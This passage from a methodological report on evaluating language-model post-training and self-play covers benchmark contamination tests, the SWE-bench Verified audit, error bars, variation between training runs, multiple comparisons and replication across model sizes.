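| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00 | 13.33 | 0.00 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When given only the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than all three models. Skill at mathematics could not explain why Qwen completed the older problems exactly but none of the newer ones, so its training data almost certainly included many of the older ones.

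A model with this kind of memory could also reproduce test problems when acting as the creator. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same completion pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

Completion tests can give false alarms when the ending is easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, although neither model can have seen them in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared several models and included a newer benchmark, which helps to rule out such false alarms.

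The tests can also miss contamination, because a model may remember a solution without remembering the exact question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems. Yet when Yan and colleagues examined a version of the model trained with meaningless rewards, they found that scores changed most on MinervaMath and MATH-500. Either the completion test missed contamination in MinervaMath or the change had another cause. It is also best to test the base model before any self-play, because Wang, Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning weakened all ten detection methods they tried.

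OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a more elaborate memory test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each requiring a model to resolve a real issue in open-source software. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit them from three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so the effect on the models' scores is unclear.

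The audit also covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks (about 82) had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test even when other correct solutions fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not mention. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases.

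### Newly written test items

The surest way to avoid remembered questions is to write new ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the reward gave partial credit:

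$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 scores about 0.75.

Only correct rewards gave stable gains, raising the model's average reward above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, while inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, caused performance to collapse. On MATH-500, even random rewards had raised the same model's accuracy, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that those gains came from memorised problems.

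The completion results make memorisation a plausible explanation, but the arithmetic experiment does not rule out others. MATH-500 problems require a model to find a method, while the new problems only require careful calculation. The reward also changed, from all-or-nothing to partial credit. Random rewards might, for example, teach a model to set out answers in the expected format, which has nothing to do with memory but might help on one kind of problem and not the other.

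The same difficulty affects simpler comparisons of old and new items. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the common practice of treating a model's lower score on items written after its training data ends as a sign of contamination. The new items may be harder. Researchers can check this by testing a second model that cannot have seen either set. A similar drop in its score would point to difficulty rather than memorisation.

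New items can also be too similar to the old ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as on the items used in training. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, did not improve. A researcher who tested only on unseen MuSR items might therefore have mistaken the gain for better reasoning in general.

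In a more realistic experiment, three models were trained on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded MuSR items. Their accuracy on unseen MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than with training on clean data alone, a smaller but still substantial effect.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. Reworded items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, brought no clear gain on unseen puzzles. Reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy on a different benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%. The TrueDetective result is also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it both before and after training. A good second benchmark tests the same skill in a different format and is easy enough for the model to score well above chance.

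### Why contamination can inflate a gain

If the base model has already seen the test, its score is too high both before and after self-play, and the error might seem to cancel in the gain. Whether it does depends on what training does to the memory. Each score can be written as ability $A$ plus the points $L$ that a model owes to having seen test items. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained model, the gain is

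$$G = (A_1 - A_0) + (L_1 - L_0)$$

The error cancels only if $L_1 = L_0$.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested this with four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items added near the beginning. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but were about level with the clean models' by the end of pretraining. Both versions then went through the same fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with no test items in the data. Afterwards the contaminated version led by more than two points in nearly every comparison, and by as much as four in one.

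In these experiments $L$ was close to zero before the final training and two to four points after it. Anyone reporting a contaminated model's gain would have attributed those points to the method. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not test DPO or self-play, and their error bars exclude variation between training runs, so the size of the effect in self-play is uncertain.

Yan and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards made the correct answers to MATH-500 problems more probable, but made the full text of the problems and answers less probable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less probable. These results fit the idea that training can make remembered answers easier to retrieve without improving the model's reasoning.

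A model can also forget benchmark items it has memorised, in which case contamination makes the gain look too small. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of contamination grows with the number of copies in the training data and shrinks with further training. The effect of 144 copies was still detectable after much more training.

Contamination can still distort a comparison between two methods that start from the same base model, because one may bring out more of the memorised test data than the other. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, supervised fine-tuning usually widened the contaminated model's lead over the uncontaminated one more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models a lead on related, unseen tests, so some of what they learned from the test items was useful elsewhere.

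A practical check is to measure the gain on the published benchmark and again on new items of the same kind. If a method gains 8 points on the old items and 3 on the new ones, memorisation may account for up to 5 points of the published gain. Differences in difficulty between the two sets could also explain some of that gap, so an uncontaminated model should be tested on both.

### Hidden tests and benchmark saturation

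Keeping test items private is another common safeguard. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that hiding the test data did not slow saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. They calculated a saturation index from the scores of the top five models:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

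where $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and SE the standard error of their difference. To stop very large tests from dominating, they calculated SE as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$. An index near 1 means that the five models are too close to tell apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, while public and private ones did not differ clearly.

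Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, so this result does not settle whether hidden tests resist contamination. In addition, the index measures how closely the top scores cluster, which can happen because the models have all mastered the task, because they have all seen the answers, or because the test is too small.

Contamination can lower the saturation index. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86% on a 400-item test, which gives an index of 0.86. If the best model then trains on some of the test items and rises to 95%, the index falls to 0.38 and the benchmark looks less saturated.

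Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test can make models' scores converge even when no test items leak into training data. Hiding the items makes leaks less likely, but researchers who can submit every checkpoint for scoring can still choose the one that happens to score best.

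## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

A checkpoint or a method can score best by luck. If researchers repeated an experiment with other test prompts, new responses or another random seed, every score would change a little. A gain is convincing only if it is larger than these changes. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for estimating this uncertainty, notes that most evaluation scores still come without error bars. It adds that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

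### Four sources of chance variation

| Source | What differs by chance | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Another 500 prompts of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder | Calculate it from the spread of scores across prompts |
| Response sampling | The model writes a different response to the same prompt | Sample several responses to each prompt |
| Judge | The judge gives a different verdict on the same responses | Ask for several verdicts on the same responses |
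| Training run | Another random seed produces a different model | Train again from the start |

Repeating one step of an experiment measures only the variation from that step. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model always answers a given question the same way, repeating the test gives the same scores. A different set of 100 questions could still reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about five questions.

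Variation between training runs takes the most compute to measure. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on each of 25 machine-learning tasks, which gave 250 results per model. They note that they did not retrain the models between runs. The results therefore measure how much a trained model's performance varies from run to run, but not how much it would change if the model were retrained.

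Researchers can check the variation from response sampling and the judge together by sampling two sets of responses from the same model and having the judge compare them. Since the true difference is zero, any gap is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

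### The standard error of a win rate

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. If each of $n$ prompts is an independent win or loss, a win rate $p$ and the difference between two win rates have the standard errors

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}(p_1 - p_2) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(p_1)^2 + \text{SE}(p_2)^2}$$

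By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time.

On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, eva scores 60.1% with a standard error of 2.19 points, and the earlier checkpoint scores 51.6% with a standard error of 2.23 points. The difference of 8.5 points has a standard error of 3.13, so it is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. The table shows the same calculation for other published results.

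| Comparison | Prompts | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eva and the earlier checkpoint, 60.1 and 51.6 | 500 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| eva and rewriting without selection, 60.1 and 57.5 | 500 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Three eva rounds and three rounds on human prompts, 62.2 and 61.2 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| eva and the earlier checkpoint on AlpacaEval, 55.35 and 55.01 | 805 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
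| SPPO and Snorkel's DPO model on AlpacaEval, 28.53 and 26.39 | 805 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Only the first difference is significant. The others could easily be chance, including the 2.6 points that eva's selection rule appears to add.

These figures are approximate. The AlpacaEval judge outputs probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses, so the formula probably overstates the error there. It may understate the error on Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts but only 250 topics, because a model that does well on one prompt about a topic may also do well on the other. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for related questions, which treats each group of them as a unit. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error. With two prompts per topic, clustering can add at most 41%, which would reduce eva's result from 2.7 standard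 errors to 1.9.

### Pairing the results

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different prompts. In fact both models answered the same ones, and a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired analysis takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models on each prompt and measures how much these differences vary:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

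Suppose the new model wins on 300 of 500 prompts and the old one on 258, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. The unpaired standard error of this difference is 3.1 points, so the difference is 2.7 standard errors. If only the new model wins on 84 prompts, only the old model wins on 42, and the two have the same result on the other 374, the paired standard error is 2.2 points and the difference is 3.8 standard errors.

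These invented figures assume a typical degree of agreement. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference about equals the variance of a single model's score. That is half the unpaired variance, so pairing would typically multiply the last column of the table by 1.4. The gain of 1.0 point would still be only about 0.5 standard errors. The exact calculation requires both models' results on every prompt, so readers can't do it from published averages.

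Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the uncertainty further. In paired comparisons, Wang found that response sampling usually causes more variation than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring near 50% can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated sampling lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller calculates that when question difficulty is evenly spread, two responses per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds.

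These standard errors estimate how much the comparison between the same two models would vary across prompts. They don't cover variation between training runs, but a claim about a method also concerns the models it would produce with other random seeds.

### Reported gains that shrank on re-testing

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models that other groups had trained to reason about mathematics. They tested every model on the same software and hardware, with ten random seeds for each smaller benchmark and three for each larger one. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds, for a small DeepSeek model and three models derived from it by reinforcement learning.

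| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the models and found no significant improvement. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and a single run of each model could easily have shown either a ten-point gain or a loss.

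Other gains held up. DeepScaleR improved on both AIME tests, and reinforcement learning raised one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500. Reported gains shrank partly because of chance and partly because the original papers had used different prompts, sampling settings and software. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME 2024 score varying by up to 8 points between computer clusters even after averaging over several seeds.

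The random seeds in these tests affected only how the trained models sampled their answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any model, so the standard deviations in the table do not include variation between training runs.

### How self-play can amplify differences between runs

In iterated self-play, two runs with different seeds soon train on different data, because each round trains on the last round's output. In ordinary fine-tuning, they would train on the same data in a different order. Suppose one model happens to write slightly longer responses after the first round. The reward model then has more long responses to score, and if it scores them higher, the second round makes the model's responses longer still. If the model is also the creator, its training prompts change as well.

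A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $e_t$ be the number of points by which a run is above or below the average run after round $t$:

$$e_t = a\,e_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the new chance variation in each round, and $a$ is the share of the previous difference that carries over. If $u_t$ has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation between runs is as follows.

| Share carried over, $a$ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
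|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The value of $a$ probably depends on the method. SPIN uses the same reference answers in every round, which should bring diverging runs closer together. A method whose creator adapts to the solver has less to keep its runs from diverging. The papers that introduced SPIN, SPPO and eva report no spread between seeds, so $a$ can't be estimated from their results.

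### Measured variation between training runs

Three studies trained language models repeatedly with different seeds, though none used self-play of the kind in SPIN, SPPO or eva. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to iterated self-play, because it had AI agents choose training data for a smaller model over five rounds, using each round's results to plan the next.

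| Study | Model size (billion parameters) | Runs per setting | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues | 32 | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| Zheng, Chambon and colleagues | 7 | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Mostly 1 to 3, up to 6.9 |

The three Greek runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already compared several datasets and training schedules, with one run for each. All the differences they had interpreted were smaller than that range, and the repeated runs invalidated five of their written conclusions.

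Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation of their runs. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues found a small spread at 32 billion parameters in each of three reward settings, and those nine runs together suggest a true standard deviation below about 1.1 points. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in spread between the two studies.

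In the low-scoring Greek run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt had asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Its score on logic questions also fell from about 55% to 35.6%. This looks more like an occasional breakdown than a small random shift. When a test requires a particular answer format, a small change in behaviour can cause a large change in score.

Differences in training data may account for some of the spread in *PARETORSI-GYM*. When the same agent worked on the same base model more than once, the lists of datasets it chose overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists. By contrast, the runs in the programming study all used one fixed set of problems. Self-play methods with a creator also train on different data in each run, so their spread may also be closer to 1 to 3 points than to half a point.

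How much results vary also depends on model size and training algorithm. In the programming study, results varied more for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the 32-billion-parameter ones. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five kinds of training on three models with three seeds each and measured the political opinions the models expressed. The typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training. DPO generally reduced it, which is mildly encouraging for self-play methods that use DPO, although the study did not train models over repeated rounds of their own output.

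The spread also depends on what researchers measure, so a small spread on one benchmark does not guarantee a small spread on another. All three Greek models reasoned in Greek every time, and their typical reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words. In the programming study, the share of correct programs hardly changed between seeds, but in one setting the rate of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

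### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the gain and on the standard deviation between runs. Let $\sigma$ be that standard deviation and $\Delta$ the true gain. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, each method needs about

$$R = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 2 points needs about 16 runs per method and a gain of 4 points about 4. The formula assumes that researchers know the standard deviation already. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, the numbers rise to about 17 and 6.

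| Standard deviation between runs | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 4 points | Gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 4.4 | 76 | 19 | 5 |

These figures, like the 16 and 4 above, do not include the correction for small samples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did a similar calculation and found that, for a 90% chance of detection, they needed about 11 runs per method for their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either.

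Training variation also weakens the published comparisons. If eva's model and the earlier checkpoint each had a training standard deviation of 2 points, the unpaired standard error of their difference would rise from 3.1 to 4.2 points, and the gain of 8.5 points would fall from 2.7 to 2.0 standard errors. With a training standard deviation of 4.4 points, the gain would fall to 1.2 standard errors. These calculations somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because eva's model started from that checkpoint and the two share some of their training variation.

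More training runs do not make up for a small test set. If every run is tested on the same 30 problems, the average over many runs will be precise for those problems but may not hold for others.

### Multiple comparisons and the best round

The more benchmarks a paper uses, the more likely it is to find a gain by chance. If a method has no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one significant difference 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the nine tests of eva's main DPO model, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors. The unpaired Arena-Hard gain of 2.7 standard errors is just below that threshold, but it exceeds the threshold of 2.39 for the three chat benchmarks alone.

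If researchers name one benchmark as their main result before training, that result needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and they can report the others as supporting evidence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly predicted in advance that carefully selected training examples would beat random ones by more than 2 points. The selected examples won by 0.5 points, and the prediction made it hard to present that as a success.

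Choosing the best training round by its test score has the same effect as running many tests. *PARETORSI-GYM* shows how much this choice can matter. The agents saw scores on one set of tests after each round, and Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the final results on a different set. The table gives the gain for the strongest agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, averaged across three base models and five subjects.

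| Round reported | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The last round | 1.0 |
| The round with the best score on the agent's own tests | 2.3 |
| The best round for each subject, chosen on the final tests | 4.1 |

All three figures come from the same training runs. The 2.3 is a fair result because the agent's tests and the final tests have no questions in common. The 4.1 combines different rounds for different subjects, so it does not describe a model anyone could use, which is why Wang, Wu and colleagues label it an oracle. The difference between 2.3 and 4.1 reflects both real strengths of particular rounds and luck.

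Chance may explain most of SPIN's peak on Mistral-7B. The third round scored 49.33, while the five rounds averaged 48.57, only 0.15 points above the base model. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. With that much variation, the best of five equally good models would score about 0.6 points above their average, and the third round was 0.8 points above.

Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids this bias. Researchers who want to choose the best round can do so on separate development prompts and use the test prompts only once.

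### When one run can be enough

Repeating every experiment would take a lot of compute, since one 32-billion-parameter run in the programming study used 256 processors for about 44 hours. Some claims, however, do not need repeated runs.

One run is enough to show that something can happen. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That disproves the claim that a rising reward always means a better model, but it doesn't show how often reward rises while accuracy falls.

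A single run can also be enough when the effect is much larger than any plausible variation. The eva model scored 18.8 points above the original Gemma model on Arena-Hard. The original model is fixed, so only the trained one varies between runs. Even with a training standard deviation of 4.4 points, the gain would be about 3.5 standard errors. This supports the claim that the whole training procedure helped on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the much smaller differences between eva and other training methods are real.

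Some claims are about one particular model. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that model behaves, and models trained with other seeds are irrelevant to that decision. The company still needs enough prompts, responses and verdicts to measure the behaviour well.

Single runs in several related settings can partly replace repeated runs in one. Under four training algorithms, training with eva scored higher on Arena-Hard than training on new human prompts, by 0.3, 1.2, 3.1 and 6.1 points. If the four algorithms count as four repeats, the average lead is 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.3. The lead is therefore 2.1 standard errors above zero, below the 3.2 needed for significance with only four results. It is encouraging that eva led in all four, but four results are too few to establish an advantage over human prompts.

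## Replication across base models and model sizes

All four of eva's comparisons with human prompts used the same Gemma model, so even a decisive lead would have shown only that the method works on that model. To test whether a method works more widely, researchers have to repeat the training on models from other developers, of other sizes and with different earlier training. This needn't be expensive, as Li (2026) completed about 240 training runs for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* with roughly $705 of computing time.

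### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Li trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of responses from the models. All the algorithms used the same software, data and learning rate.

The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. KTO is related to DPO and learns from single responses labelled good or bad. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method. Li ran it only on the two smaller models because it needs more hardware.

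| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The remaining two algorithms, both variants of SGRPO, did much worse than SGRPO itself.

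SimPO was the worst method in the table at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, added 23 points to the 1.5B model but less than one point to the 7B model, perhaps because the larger model's own solutions were already about as good as those in the dataset. Testing only one of these sizes would have led to the wrong recommendation for the other.

The differences between methods also depended on the test. Li tested five of the trained 1.5B models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and on three general tests of science knowledge and common sense. The best and worst models differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the average of the general tests. On the general tests, every trained model stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Li reports that the methods ranked differently on MATH, but a single score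 there has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking means little.

### Problems with the ranking

The untrained 3B model scores lower than the 0.5B model because the strict scoring rule accepts an answer only in the expected format. A more lenient rule, which also accepts a number found elsewhere in the response, raises the untrained 3B model's score from 10.7% to 62.9%. Supervised fine-tuning improved the 3B model's score by more than 7 points under strict scoring, but under lenient scoring it lowered the score by 19 points, and DPO and SimPO lowered it slightly more.

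The scoring rule affects the 7B ranking too.

| Algorithm | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, lenient | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With lenient scoring, DPO leads at 7B and SimPO comes fourth of five. But lenient scoring also makes mistakes. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its lenient one, which can happen only if the lenient rule sometimes extracts the wrong number from a response that also contains the right answer in the right format. SimPO therefore solved at least 85.8% of the problems and DPO at least 85.0%, but these minimums don't show which was better. The broader finding is more secure, because supervised fine-tuning falls from first of these five methods at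 1.5B to last at 7B under either rule.

Li also changed the type of fine-tuning with model size, updating all the weights in the smaller models but training the 7B model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Nobody ran the 7B model with full fine-tuning, but Li did repeat three of the methods at 3B with LoRA, and the strict scores hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that the type of fine-tuning doesn't matter, because strict scores at 3B mostly measure formatting.

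A software fault had removed nearly all variation between seeds. The component that shuffles the training data ignored the seed, so supposedly separate runs produced identical models. After fixing it, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, although SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The first table uses the new averages, and the second uses the original runs. Two DPO runs at 3B scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size comes from a single run of each.

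The study is therefore good evidence that a ranking of methods at one model size can fail to hold at another, but weaker evidence about which method is best at 7B. It covers one model family and trains only on mathematics, so it does not show how the same methods would rank on chat benchmarks.

### SPPO's loss without SPPO's self-play

In a second experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. After correction for 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. SPPO's loss ranked third of the 20 and scored 2.8 points higher than DPO, but this difference just missed significance even without the correction (p = 0.052).

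Li's experiment was too small to establish its conclusion that changing the loss brings negligible gains. The standard deviation between seeds was typically about 2 points, so with five seeds and the corrected threshold, a variant would need a true lead of about 7 points to have an 80% chance of detection. A real 3-point advantage for SPPO's loss would usually have gone undetected. It is also unexplained why 12 of the 20 variants had identical final training losses for all five seeds when every variant's test scores differed between seeds.

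More importantly, the experiment did not test SPPO as a self-play method. Li held the training data fixed and changed only the loss, whereas in SPPO the updated model writes new responses in every round. Li's software also includes SPIN, but Li reports no result for it.

Those new responses can matter more than the loss. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that extra passes over an unchanged dataset improved SPACE only slightly, while another round using responses regenerated by the latest model improved it substantially. They also built self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, which improved on the base model but declined after peaking, as SPIN did. Li's result therefore can't confirm or refute the published gains from three rounds of SPPO.

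### The fit between model and task

Li's study varies size within one model family. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two models of similar size from different families, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and logic. They proposed that several surprising results in reinforcement learning, including gains from rewards unrelated to correctness, depend on how well the model already fits the task.

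They measured fit by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets 4 of 16 samples right has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@4 of 73%. Although it often fails on a single attempt, it already produces some correct answers, which training can make more frequent.

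One of their experiments is close to self-play. The model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. The table compares scores, in percent, from this majority-vote training with those from training on known answers. SynLogic and BBH are sets of logic and reasoning tasks, and Operation is one part of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test.

| Test | Model | Fit | Before training | Majority vote | Known answers |
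|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | Strong | 40.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| MATH500 | Llama | Weak | 32.5 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Operation | Qwen | Strong | 27.2 | 56.4 | 82.4 |
| Operation | Llama | Strong | 60.4 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| SynLogic | Qwen | Weak | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| SynLogic | Llama | Weak | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 |
| BBH | Qwen | Weak | 45.2 | 33.6 | 62.7 |
| BBH | Llama | Weak | 38.6 | 35.9 | 49.1 |

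Known answers helped in every row. Majority voting nearly matched them for Qwen on MATH500, did almost nothing on SynLogic and made both models worse on BBH. A researcher who tested only Qwen on mathematics, as many did, would have concluded that models hardly need correct answers. Similarly, training on a single example raised Qwen's MATH500 score to 65.2%, not far below its result with the full dataset, but lowered Llama's to 30.3%.

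The explanation is plausible for SynLogic, where the most common answer is nearly always wrong, but it doesn't account for two other results. Majority voting raised Llama's MATH500 score by 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 for known answers, even though Llama supposedly fits mathematics poorly. On the Counterfactual part of KOR-Bench, voting slightly lowered both models' scores, even though both supposedly fit it well. The two models also differ in more than family, because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not.

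Researchers testing a self-play method should measure each base model's pass@k before training and report it beside the gain. If the method fails on a new model, pass@k helps show whether the method is weak or the model produced too few correct answers to learn from. Chat requests have no correct answers to count, so researchers could instead have an independent judge score the best of several responses.

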